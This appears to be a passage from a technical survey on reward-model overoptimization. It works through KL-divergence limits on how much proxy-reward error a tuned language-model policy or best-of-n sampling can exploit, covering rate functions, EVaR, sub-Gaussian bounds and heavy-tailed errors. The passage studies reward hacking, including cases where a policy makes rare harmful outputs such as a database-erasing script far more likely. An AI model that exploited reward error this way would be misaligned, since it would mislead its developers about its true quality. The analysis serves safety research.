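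They then compare a policy tilted by the true reward with one tilted by the proxy at the same β. The two differ by the weight exp(e/β), so they conclude that the damage from proxy error grows exponentially as the penalty falls. But their formula is a covariance, so large errors do damage only if they are related to the true reward. If V and e are independent under π0, the two policies have the same average true reward at every β. In the normal example with unit variances and β = 0.71, both gain 1.41. The error still wastes divergence, because the proxy-tilted policy uses 2 nats and the other uses only 1. A policy tilted by the true reward would gain 2 if it also used 2 nats.

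The Jeffreys formula is consistent with reward gain growing as the square root of the KL divergence, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues also say that it disproves this. For a normal reward with variance σ², tilting moves the mean by λσ². The KL divergence in each direction is λ²σ²/2, so the Jeffreys divergence is λ²σ². Multiplying by β = 1/λ gives a gain of λσ², which equals σ√(2 KL), the square-root law. The agreement is easy to miss because the factor β shrinks as the policy moves further from π0.

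They are wrong for the same reason to say that no policy can achieve Mroueh's square-root limit, since a tilted normal reward achieves it. The law can fail for other rewards. If the reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, a gain of 10 takes only 7.6 nats, while a normal reward with the same variance would gain 3.9 for the same KL. The Jeffreys formula covers both cases, so it shows that the square-root law is not universal. Mroueh had already acknowledged this by assuming light tails.

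### Best-of-n as a near-tilt

Best-of-n optimizes the proxy without training, by drawing n responses from π0 and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact distribution when no two responses have the same reward. The probability of returning y is the probability that all n draws score at most U(y), minus the probability that they all score strictly less. So no response can become more than n times as likely as under π0, whereas a tilt sets no such limit in advance.

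Suppose that proxy rewards vary continuously, and let u be a response's percentile, the probability that a draw from π0 scores lower. All n draws fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the density ratio is the derivative, n u^(n−1). This can also be written as n exp((n−1) log u), so best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy. Its score is the logarithm of the percentile instead of U, and its scale is n − 1. If the proxy reward determines the response, averaging the log density ratio gives

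KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Earlier work, including work by OpenAI and by Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as a general equality. Beirami and colleagues prove that for a finite set of responses it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better one, its divergence would be only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

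The formula is nearly exact when repeated responses are rare. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ = one in a million. Long free-form answers often meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers do not. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many responses, each has its own reward, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. He also extends the upper bound to cases where different responses share a reward, provided that a random draw based only on the reward can reproduce the distribution of responses. Because the formula is an upper bound, it gives a valid K for a safety bound even when the actual divergence is smaller.

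How much does best-of-n lose by tilting towards the wrong score? For a normal proxy reward, the table compares its gain, in standard deviations of U, with the gain of the true proxy tilt at the same divergence:

| n | KL | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the proxy tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

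Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain in each row, and it also came close to the limit in the language-model experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Like the tilt, it selects on U alone, so it divides the gain between true reward and error in the same proportion. With V and e independent and of unit variance, n = 16 gives a true gain of 1.25 and an exploited error of 1.25, while the worst-case exploited error at that divergence is 1.92.

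When rewards are bounded, Mroueh also bounds the divergence from best-of-n to the proxy-tilted policy with K = log n, but the bound grows exponentially with λ. For rewards spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and n = 8, the actual divergence is 0.54 nats, while the bound exceeds ten billion.

Soft best-of-n comes closer to a proxy tilt than ordinary best-of-n does. It draws n responses from the reference policy π0 and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λU). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes three limiting cases. Soft best-of-n matches the reference policy at λ = 0, becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ goes to infinity, and approaches the proxy-tilted policy as n grows with λ fixed. The paper also finds that the softer choice reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

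Khalaf and colleagues also state the zero-covariance condition for soft best-of-n, but it is only approximate when n is finite. The rate of change of true reward is then the average covariance of V and U within a batch of n draws, which omits the variation between batches.

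## The exact tradeoff between KL budget and exploitable error

The change-of-measure bound limits how much error a policy can exploit with a given KL budget. A developer can also ask the reverse question: how many nats does a policy need to raise its expected error by a given amount t? The answer is the rate function,

ψ*(t) = sup over λ of (λt − ψ(λ))

For t ≥ 0, negative values of λ don't affect the supremum of λt − ψ(λ). Jensen's inequality gives ψ(λ) ≥ 0, so this expression is at most zero when λ is negative, and it already equals zero at λ = 0.

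### The least KL for a given error

Suppose that a policy π has exploited error t. The change-of-measure inequality then gives λt ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ψ(λ) for every positive λ, and therefore

KL(π‖π0) ≥ λt − ψ(λ)

Maximizing the right-hand side over λ gives KL(π‖π0) ≥ ψ*(t), so a policy needs at least ψ*(t) nats of divergence to exploit t units of error. The tilted policy π_λ with ψ′(λ) = t attains this bound, because its divergence is λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) = λt − ψ(λ), and ψ′(λ) = t is also the condition that maximizes λt − ψ(λ). *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) reaches the same equations for small budgets while studying how much a slightly wrong input distribution can distort the results of a simulation, such as one of a queue.

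To invert the function, note that ψ*(t) ≤ K means that λt − ψ(λ) ≤ K for every positive λ. Dividing by λ turns this into t ≤ (K + ψ(λ))/λ for every positive λ. The largest t that a budget K allows is therefore

ψ*⁻¹(K) = inf over λ > 0 of (K + ψ(λ))/λ

This is the change-of-measure bound again. Even when no tilted policy has an exploited error equal to t, other policies come arbitrarily close to the bound, so it cannot be improved using only K and the distribution of e under π0.

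### The shape of the curve

Plotted against the KL budget K, the largest exploitable error is a curve that starts at the origin, because a policy with no budget is the reference policy. The slope at any point is 1/λ, where λ is the best scale for that budget. The best λ grows from zero as K increases, so the curve rises vertically at first and then flattens. In the earlier three-response example, the largest exploitable error is 0.96 at half a nat, where the slope is about 1.1 units of error per nat. At 2 nats, the error is 2.15 and the slope has fallen to about 0.6.

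The first nats of KL budget add the most exploitable error, so doubling the budget at most doubles the error, and halving the budget removes less than half of it.

The curve in that example becomes flat at 3.00 nats, where the policy gives only the worst response. Hu and Hong (2013) show in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the curve is flat from a budget of K onward exactly when the error has a maximum and the reference policy π0 reaches it with probability at least exp(−K). If errors under π0 come arbitrarily close to an upper limit but never reach it, the curve approaches that limit without reaching it. If the error has no upper limit, the curve keeps rising as the budget grows.

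The curve can also end as a straight line. If ψ is finite only up to some λ_max, each additional nat raises the exploitable error by at least 1/λ_max. The earlier example with density proportional to exp(−e)/e⁴ has λ_max = 1. Its curve bends until K = 0.15 and then rises by exactly one unit per nat.

Two papers overlook this case. *How biased is your model?* (Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2017) derives the same curve as a limit on the bias of a prediction made with the wrong probability model. It states that if tilting cannot use the whole budget, the quantity of interest must have a maximum. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) states that a tilted distribution attains the worst case unless the reference distribution reaches the maximum with probability exp(−K) or more. The example contradicts both claims, since its error has no maximum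 and no tilted policy uses more than 0.15 nats. The second paper sets a derivative to zero at the best λ, which is not justified when the best λ is the endpoint λ_max. The formula for the curve remains correct.

### Normal, exponential and rare errors

If the proxy error is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then ψ(λ) = λ²/2. The supremum of λt − ψ(λ) is at λ = t, so ψ*(t) = t²/2. Setting ψ*(t) equal to the KL budget K gives an exploitable error of √(2K).

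Another is exponential with mean 1, shifted down by 1 so that its mean is 0. Its variance is also 1, but large values are much more common than under the normal distribution. For λ below 1,

ψ(λ) = −λ − log(1 − λ)

Setting ψ′(λ) = t gives λ = t/(1 + t), and substituting this back gives

ψ*(t) = t − log(1 + t)

The inverse can be written with the Lambert function, which solves w exp(w) = x for w, but not with elementary functions alone. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) uses the Lambert function to give explicit formulas for the exponential, gamma, Poisson and several other distributions, where previously only the normal distribution had an explicit formula.

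The last error is a rare failure. The reference policy fails with probability p = one in a million, at an error of 10, and all its other responses have no error. To raise the failure probability to q at the least cost, a policy should leave the proportions among the other responses unchanged. The cost is then the two-outcome KL divergence

ψ*(t) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with t = 10(q − p)

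| K | Exploitable error, normal | Exploitable error, exponential | Exploitable error, rare failure | Failure probability under the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.61 | 7.63 | 76% |

Normal and exponential errors allow similar exploitation at 0.1 nats, but at 10 nats the exponential error allows nearly three times as much. At that point, another nat adds 1.08 units of exploitable error in the exponential case and only 0.22 in the normal case. Mroueh notes that heavier reward tails under the reference policy are useful because they raise the ceiling on the possible gain, but heavier tails in the error raise the ceiling on exploitation in the same way.

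One nat of KL can raise a failure's probability from one in a million to almost one in ten. Making the failure certain takes log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, at which point the exploited error stops growing, at just under 10. Starting with a rarer failure helps surprisingly little, because the KL needed depends on the logarithm of its original probability p. If p were one in a trillion, one nat could still raise the probability to 4.3%. Training need not move the policy in that direction, but the KL budget alone doesn't prevent it.

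### Small budgets

With the earlier small-λ approximation ψ(λ) ≈ λ²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of e under π0, the bound becomes K/λ + λσ²/2. Its minimum is at λ = √(2K)/σ, so for small K

ψ*⁻¹(K) ≈ σ√(2K)

This holds for every error that has a finite variance and a finite ψ(λ) for some positive λ, whatever the rest of its distribution looks like. Lam, who assumes finite exponential moments on both sides of zero, also works out the next term:

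ψ*⁻¹(K) ≈ σ√(2K) + (κ₃/(3σ²)) K

Here κ₃ is the average cube of the centred error, which is positive when the right tail is longer and zero when the error is symmetric. For the exponential error, κ₃ = 2, and the two terms give 0.51 at K = 0.1 and 2.08 at K = 1, close to the exact values of 0.52 and 2.15.

Lam points out that for the largest possible fall in an average, the square-root term changes sign but the next term does not. The average true reward can therefore fall by at most about σ_V√(2K) − (κ₃/(3σ_V²))K, where σ_V² and κ₃ are now computed for V. A true reward with a long left tail has negative κ₃, so it can fall further.

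How small K must be for the square-root formula to be accurate depends on the error. The rare failure has a standard deviation of 0.01, so at K = 0.1 the formula gives 0.0045, about one twenty-seventh of the true value of 0.12. Adding Lam's second term gives 0.34, which is too high. The approximation is accurate only when the budget is so small that the failure probability hardly changes in relative terms. Doubling that probability takes only 0.00000039 nats, and at that budget the formula is already 12% too low. For an error of this kind, K must be well under a millionth of a nat, and no practical training run stays within that.

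The comparison with the other two errors is fairer if the failure has an error of 1,000 instead of 10, which gives it the same variance as theirs, 1. One nat then allows 95 units of exploited error, compared with 1.41 for the normal and 2.15 for the exponential. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler use a family of such examples to show that no finite moment can bound the curve. If a failure of size m has probability 1/m², the average squared error is 1 for every m. But once m is large enough, the largest expected error for a budget K is at least mK/(2 log m), which grows without limit as m increases. A developer who knows only the error's variance therefore can't put an upper limit on exploitation at any positive budget.

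### Chernoff's bound and Cramér's theorem

Even without a tuned policy, the rate function also describes how likely the average error of n independent responses from the reference policy is to exceed its expected value by t or more.

Apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of λ times the summed error. The probability is at most exp(−n(λt − ψ(λ))) for every positive λ, and choosing the best λ gives Chernoff's bound:

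P(average error ≥ E_π0[e] + t) ≤ exp(−nψ*(t))

Cramér's theorem shows that the exponent is exact, meaning that the logarithm of the probability, divided by n, approaches −ψ*(t) as n grows. Harald Cramér came to the problem from insurance, where companies need to know the probability that total claims will far exceed their expected value. The normal approximation given by the central limit theorem fails that far from the mean. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, Cramér (1938) replaced it with an exponentially decaying expression whose exponent, in the notation used here, is λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) with ψ′(λ) = t.

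For the exponential error with n = 20 and t = 1, the exact probability is about 0.00018. The normal approximation gives 0.000004, about 45 times too small. Chernoff's bound is valid but loose, at 0.0022. Cramér's expression multiplies exp(−nψ*(t)) by a factor that shrinks like 1/√n, and its leading term gives 0.00019.

The two problems have the same answer because of how likely π0 is to produce a batch typical of π. The KL divergence is the average log density ratio under π, so a typical batch of n responses from π is about exp(n KL(π‖π0)) times as likely under π as under π0. Nearly all batches from π are of this kind, so π0 produces one of them with probability about exp(−n KL(π‖π0)).

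A batch whose average error is t above the mean could resemble any policy with exploited error t. When n is large, nearly all the probability of such an average comes from the most likely kind of batch, which resembles whichever of these policies has the smallest KL divergence. The exponent is therefore the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can exploit t, which is ψ*(t). In the rare-failure example, the reference policy produces n failures in a row with probability (1/1,000,000)ⁿ = exp(−13.8n), and a policy that always fails has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

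Cramér's proof also uses the tilted distribution. He tilts the distribution of a single claim until its mean equals the threshold. An average near the threshold is typical under the tilted distribution, so he can apply the central limit theorem there and then convert the result back to the original distribution.

His paper also contains the counterpart of the small-budget rule. When the deviation of the average shrinks towards zero as n grows, but slowly enough that its probability still vanishes, the ratio of the logarithm of that probability to the logarithm for a normal error with the same variance approaches 1. For a fixed deviation, the two logarithms generally differ by a constant factor. For the exponential error at t = 1, the exponent is 0.31 per draw, compared with 0.50 for the normal error.

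### Entropic value-at-risk

Banks and insurers use related risk measures, with a financial loss in place of the proxy error. One of them, the value-at-risk at level s, is the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability s. By Chernoff's bound, a single draw of e exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−ψ*(t)). Setting this bound equal to s = exp(−K) gives t = ψ*⁻¹(K), so the mean plus ψ*⁻¹(K) is an upper bound on the value-at-risk.

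Ahmadi-Javid named this bound the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). In these terms,

largest exploited error for budget K = EVaR of e at level exp(−K) − E_π0[e]

A budget of 3 nats, for example, corresponds to a level of about 5%.

EVaR is also at least as large as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share s of cases. A policy that draws from π0 until it gets a response in the worst share s = exp(−K) has a KL divergence of K nats from π0, and its expected error is the CVaR. EVaR is the largest expected error that any policy can reach with the same KL budget, so it cannot be smaller than the CVaR. For the exponential error at one nat, sampling from the worst 37% of responses exploits 1 unit, compared with the maximum of 2.15.

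In the rare-failure case, the worst 37% of responses include every failure but are almost all harmless, so sampling only from them raises the failure probability to just 2.7 in a million. With the same one-nat budget, the worst policy raises it to 9.5% by shifting probability onto the failures and keeping the other responses in their original proportions. A developer who used CVaR to judge the risk of a one-nat budget would estimate the expected error at 0.000027, when it could be 0.95.

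EVaR is also subadditive, meaning that the EVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the EVaRs. This is useful when a reward model has several biases. If e is the sum of an error due to length and an error due to confident wording, a developer can calculate a limit for each at the same K and add the two. The total is a valid limit on the exploited error even if the biases are related.

### Robust optimization

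Hu and Hong arrive at the same formula from a planning problem. A planner wants to minimise an expected cost but has only an estimate of the distribution of future conditions. To be cautious, the planner chooses the decision that minimises the largest expected cost over all distributions within a KL divergence η of the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a similar approach in control theory, where a fictitious adversary can change the distribution of random disturbances but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence.

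Hu and Hong reduce the inner problem, a search over all distributions within the budget, to a minimisation over a single number α, which is 1/λ in the notation used here. If the cost is convex in the decision, the whole problem is convex in the decision and α together. The same result would apply to a developer who combines several reward models in a weighted average, because the error is linear in the weights. Given the distribution of the errors under π0, the developer could choose the weights that minimise the largest expected error within the budget.

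The fields use different symbols for the budget:

| Setting | Quantity whose average can shift | Parameter | KL budget K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward optimization | Proxy error e | K | K |
| Risk management (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler) | Loss | Confidence level α | log(1/(1 − α)) |
| Robust optimization (Hu and Hong) | Cost | Index of ambiguity η | η |
| Model bias (Gourgoulias and colleagues) | Quantity of interest | Tolerance η | η² |

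Hu and Hong admit that a planner may have no practical rule for choosing η, since nobody knows how far the true distribution is from the estimate. A developer, however, has both policies and can measure the divergence between them.

Suppose a planner requires costs to stay below a limit with probability at least 1 − β. This requirement is often hard to optimize directly, so planners can replace it with a stricter convex condition called the Bernstein approximation. Hu and Hong prove that this condition is identical to keeping the worst-case expected cost within the limit when the KL budget is η = log(1/β). For proxy error, this means that if no policy within 3 nats of the reference policy has an expected error above c, the reference policy itself exceeds c in at most 5% of responses.

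The converse is false. The reference policy with the rare failure has a positive error in only one response in a million, but a policy within 3 nats of it can have an expected error of about 2.6.

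## Bounded and sub-Gaussian error: the square-root-of-KL limit

The exact tradeoff between KL budget and exploitable error depends on the whole function ψ, which a developer rarely knows. An upper bound on ψ is enough for a valid limit, because replacing ψ with something larger can only raise (K + ψ(λ))/λ. The usual choice is the sub-Gaussian condition, ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2, which gives

exploited error ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

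for every positive λ. The small-budget approximation came from minimising the same expression, with the standard deviation in place of σ. The best λ is again √(2K)/σ, so

exploited error ≤ σ√(2K)

Because of the square root, a developer has to cut the budget to a quarter to halve the limit. Unlike the approximation, the sub-Gaussian limit holds at every K, but its σ may be far larger than the standard deviation. For normal error, σ equals the standard deviation and the limit is exact.

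The condition on ψ is also necessary. By a textbook lemma that Mroueh quotes, if σ√(2K) bounds the exploited error of every policy at every budget, then ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for all λ ≥ 0. Negative λ matters only for bounding how far the average error can fall.

A sub-Gaussian proxy also turns a KL penalty into a cap. If training with penalty coefficient β leaves the penalised objective no lower than it was at π0, the proxy gain is at least β KL(π‖π0). Write σ_U and σ_e for the sub-Gaussian parameters of the proxy reward and the error. The proxy gain is at most σ_U√(2 KL(π‖π0)), so

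KL(π‖π0) ≤ 2σ_U²/β²

and the exploited error is at most 2σ_Uσ_e/β. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the square-root bound in a similar way, to limit the range of penalty coefficients that its algorithm has to search. It assumes sub-Gaussian rewards under any policy, although the proof needs this only under the reference policy. The difference is large. A policy that gives two responses with equal probability has a reward variance of one quarter of their squared difference, so a single σ for every policy would force all rewards for a prompt to lie within 2σ of each other.

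### A limit on every training algorithm

Mroueh states the bound for the reward itself. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under π0, no policy π can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2 KL(π‖π0)). He wanted to explain why Gao and colleagues, among others, had found that proxy gains grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Like every change-of-measure bound, this limit holds for any training algorithm, and only a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails can raise it.

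The same is true of exploited error. To lower the limit on this error at a fixed KL budget, a developer has to change the reward model or the reference policy so that large errors become smaller or rarer.

Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to work on a different problem, the bias that arises when people choose which results to report after looking at the data. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes m estimates φ_1, …, φ_m and reports one of them, φ_T. Each estimate would be right on average if the analyst had chosen it in advance. If the noise in every estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the average error of the reported one is at most

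σ√(2 I(T; φ))

where I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on them. It equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates given the choice and their distribution before it. Russo and Zou apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each possible choice, optimize λ, and average the results. Their reported noise corresponds to proxy error, and selection by the analyst does the work of tuning.

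If the analyst reports the largest of m independent normal estimates that all have the same true value, the mutual information is log m and the limit is σ√(2 log m), which is nearly exact for large m. For m = 100 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.03, while the largest estimate exceeds the true value by 2.51 on average.

Russo and Zou also give a case in which their limit is useless. The analyst looks only at φ_1 and uses its value to decide which of the other, independent estimates to report. The mutual information can be as large as log(m − 1), but the bias is zero. This resembles Gao and colleagues' point that a policy can diverge without affecting either reward.

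For true reward, Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling, set by the amount of preference data. In their model the true rewards of different responses are independent, and a fraction a of all responses suits a given prompt. With M comparisons,

true gain ≤ σ_V √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so about 2aM of them suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. With 100,000 comparisons and a = 0.001, the second ceiling becomes the binding limit at 5.3 nats. Any proxy gain above that ceiling must be exploited error. The model is pessimistic in assuming that a reward model cannot learn about one response from comparisons of others.

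### Error confined to an interval

Suppose that the error always lies in an interval of length B. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of e under the tilted policy, and no variable confined to such an interval can have a variance above B²/4. Since ψ and its first derivative are both zero at λ = 0, integrating twice gives Hoeffding's lemma, ψ(λ) ≤ λ²B²/8. The error is therefore sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, and

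exploited error ≤ B√(K/2)

Pinsker's inequality gives the same result without ψ. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL(π‖π0)/2). Moving that much probability across the interval changes the average error by at most B times the total variation distance.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states this bound for proxy error. The bound applies to changes in a model's weights, selection among its outputs and rewritten prompts, as long as the developer controls the divergence between the resulting responses. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt is not enough, because a single edit can change the responses completely.

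No policy can exploit more than B, the length of the interval, so the bound is uninformative from K = 2 onwards. At the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reported in its 2022 experiments, the bound is 2.2B.

### How loose the limit can be

The monograph *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that Hoeffding's lemma can be loose because it gives the same bound wherever the mean lies in the interval. The worst case is a mean in the middle. When failures are rare, the mean is very close to one end, so the bound is loose.

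Let p be the position of the mean as a fraction of the interval, so that p = 0 at the bottom and p = 1 at the top. In 1998, Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul found the smallest σ that works at every λ for a variable that takes only the two end values:

σ² = B²(1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p))

The formula is undefined at p = 1/2, but its limit there is Hoeffding's B²/4. Kearns and Saul sketched a proof. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, could not complete that proof but gave a rigorous one by a different route. Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns–Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, later gave a direct proof.

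For the earlier failure that has an error of 10 and occurs once in a million responses, the formula gives σ = 1.90. The resulting limits are:

| K | Hoeffding or Pinsker | Kearns–Saul | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 13.8 | 26.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Berend and Kontorovich note that the Kearns–Saul bound on ψ is exact at λB = 2 log((1 − p)/p). At that λ the tilted policy fails with probability 1 − p, so the limit is exact only when the policy fails almost every time. At a KL of one nat, the limit is nearly three times too high.

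One remedy is to require the quadratic bound only for the values of λ that a given budget needs. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) derives the best constant when λ is restricted to an interval around zero. In the rare-failure example, this lowers the limit at one nat from 2.7 to 1.4.

A developer who knows the interval and the mean can do better still by dropping the quadratic. Because the exponential function is convex, moving probability from inside the interval to its ends, without changing the mean, can only raise ψ. The worst error with a given mean therefore takes only the two end values. If q is the largest probability whose two-outcome KL divergence from p is at most K, then

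exploited error ≤ B(q − p)

For the rare failure this gives 0.95, the exact answer, and it never exceeds the length of the interval.

Mroueh also applies the square-root bound with the two policies exchanged. If σ_π is the sub-Gaussian parameter under the tuned policy, the change is at most σ_π√(2 KL(π0‖π)). For the worst one-nat policy in the example, the Kearns–Saul constant gives 1.9 instead of 2.7. This version is practical for proxy reward, which a developer can measure under both policies. It is less useful for proxy error, because anyone who knows the distribution of e under the tuned policy can calculate the exploited error directly.

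### Slightly heavier tails

Exponential error is not sub-Gaussian, because its ψ is infinite from λ = 1 onwards. It belongs to a wider class called sub-gamma, whose members satisfy

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c

for some positive c. Putting λ = √(2K)/(σ + c√(2K)) into the change-of-measure bound makes K/λ equal to σ√(K/2) + cK, while the other term is at most σ√(K/2). Their sum is the limit that Mroueh gives for reward gain:

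exploited error ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

The linear term is larger when K exceeds 2σ²/c². For exponential error with mean 1, both σ and c are 1, so this happens above 2 nats. The limit is 2.4 at one nat and 14.5 at ten nats, compared with exact values of 2.15 and 12.6.

By a form of Bernstein's inequality, any error that never exceeds its mean by more than b is sub-gamma, with σ equal to its standard deviation and c = b/3. In the rare-failure example, the standard deviation is 0.01 and b is almost exactly 10, so the linear term dominates at any budget above about 0.00002 nats. The limit is 0.34 at 0.1 nats and 3.3 at one nat, and it improves on Kearns–Saul only at the smaller budget.

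Russo and Zou use a different condition, in which the sub-Gaussian bound on ψ holds only for |λ| < 1/b. Choosing λ at the edge of this range gives, in the notation used here, a limit of bK + σ²/(2b). This limit is poor for small budgets because it stays positive when K is zero. However, for K up to σ²/(2b²), the best λ lies inside the range and σ√(2K) still applies. The two formulas are equal at K = σ²/(2b²), so a developer can use the square-root formula below that budget and the linear one above it.

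### From proxy reward to true reward

Mroueh also asks what a limit on proxy gain implies for the true reward. Let π′ be the policy tilted by the proxy at scale λ, and π_V the policy tilted by the true reward at the same scale. He shows that

true gain of π′ ≤ proxy gain of π′ − (1/λ) log E_π_V[exp(λ(e − E_π0[e]))]

He then assumes that the subtracted term is at least δ KL(π_V‖π0) for some positive δ. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian, this gives

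true gain of π′ ≤ σ_U√(2 KL(π′‖π0)) − δ KL(π_V‖π0)

Mroueh presents the result as an explanation of the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. The result depends heavily on the assumption about δ. If V and e are independent and normal, the subtracted term is λσ_e²/2 and KL(π_V‖π0) is λ²σ_V²/2, so δ can be no larger than σ_e²/(λσ_V²). This limit shrinks towards zero as λ grows, and true reward never falls in that model. A fixed δ therefore requires the overrating to grow at least in proportion to the divergence.

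For best-of-n, Mroueh gives a bound in both directions, so it can also serve as a guarantee. Suppose that |U − V| ≤ ε for every response, which is a bound on the sup-norm of the error. The true gain then differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, and that distance is at most

n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

This is 0.47 for n = 4, 0.78 for n = 16 and 0.99 for n = 1,000. Pinsker's inequality gives 0.96 for n = 16. As n grows, the possible loss approaches 2ε but never exceeds it.

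The condition on ε is strict because it covers every response the reference policy could give, however rarely. If a failure has an error of 10 and all other responses have no error, ε is 10. Subtracting 5 from every proxy reward changes no decision and lowers ε to 5, but the bound still allows best-of-16 to lose 7.8. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so it can actually exploit at most 0.00016.

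### What σ measures

The standard deviation of the error never exceeds σ, but it can be far smaller. For the rare failure, the standard deviation is 0.01, while the smallest valid σ is 1.90. If the failure occurred once in a trillion responses, the standard deviation would be a thousand times smaller, but the smallest valid σ would only fall to 1.35.

The validation error of a reward model is no substitute for σ either. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no failure at all, in which case the measured error is zero. Validation data may also come from policies other than π0, under which the errors have a different distribution. Aminian and colleagues use a measure that shows how much rare errors matter:

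(1/s) log E_π0[exp(s(V − U)²)]

As s approaches zero, this measure approaches the mean squared error, and as s grows, it approaches the square of the largest error. In the rare-failure example, its square root is 0.01 at s = 0, 0.47 at s = 0.1 and 9.3 at s = 1. The error is sub-Gaussian exactly when the measure is finite for some positive s.

If U and V are both sub-Gaussian, then e is too, with a parameter of at most σ_U + σ_V. Measuring the proxy's tails is not enough to check this condition, and Mroueh acknowledges that the true reward's tails are not available in the way the proxy's are. Clipping the proxy bounds the error only if the true reward is also bounded. Aminian and colleagues assume that both rewards lie between 0 and some R_max, so the error lies between −R_max and R_max, and the limit is R_max√(2K).

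A developer can bound V by defining it as, for example, the probability that a person prefers the response to a fixed alternative. The script that erases a customer's database then lowers V by at most one unit, the same as any other answer that everyone rejects. The guarantee remains correct, but it no longer reflects how much damage the script does.

Aminian and colleagues also point out that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has only finitely many possible responses. If each response has a finite error, the error is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. But with 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about 10^5000 responses, too many to search for the largest and smallest errors. The script with an error of 1,000.9 is enough to put Hoeffding's limit at 708 for one nat of KL divergence.

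The existence of a maximum also has little effect at ordinary budgets of a few nats, where a finite set of responses can allow as much exploitation as a distribution with no maximum. If the worst response is a single string of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under π0, exploitable error stops growing only at about 6,900 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that KL-based reward guarantees depend on light tails.

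## Heavy-tailed error: why a small KL budget may limit nothing

Every bound on exploited error so far requires ψ(λ) to be finite for some λ > 0. If the error is heavy-tailed, ψ(λ) is infinite for every λ > 0, so (K + ψ(λ))/λ is also infinite and the change-of-measure bound gives no finite limit on the exploited error.

The rate function ψ*(t) is zero for every t ≥ 0, because every positive λ contributes minus infinity to its supremum. Policies can therefore exploit any amount of error at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no better proof could limit the error. Breuer and Csiszár had proved the same result for financial losses. Kwa and colleagues construct such policies explicitly for reward optimization, and the construction is simple enough to check by hand.

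### Raising the far tail to probability c/t

Let p be the probability that a response from the reference policy π0 has an error above some large threshold t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for a constant c smaller than t. It multiplies the probability of every response with an error above t by (c/t)/p and that of every other response by (1 − c/t)/(1 − p), so the relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

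The exploited error is the probability moved, c/t − p, times the gap between the average error of responses above the threshold and that of the rest. If we shift the error so that its mean under π0 is zero, the first average is more than t and the second is negative, so the gap is more than t. The exploited error is therefore more than (c/t − p)t = c − pt. Because the error has a finite mean, pt goes to zero as t grows, so the exploited error is at least c in the limit.

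The cost is the two-outcome KL divergence:

KL = (c/t) log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p))

The second term vanishes as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) log(1/p). A heavy tail means that for every a > 0, p exceeds exp(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/p) < at, so the first term is less than ca. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero while the exploited error stays at c or above.

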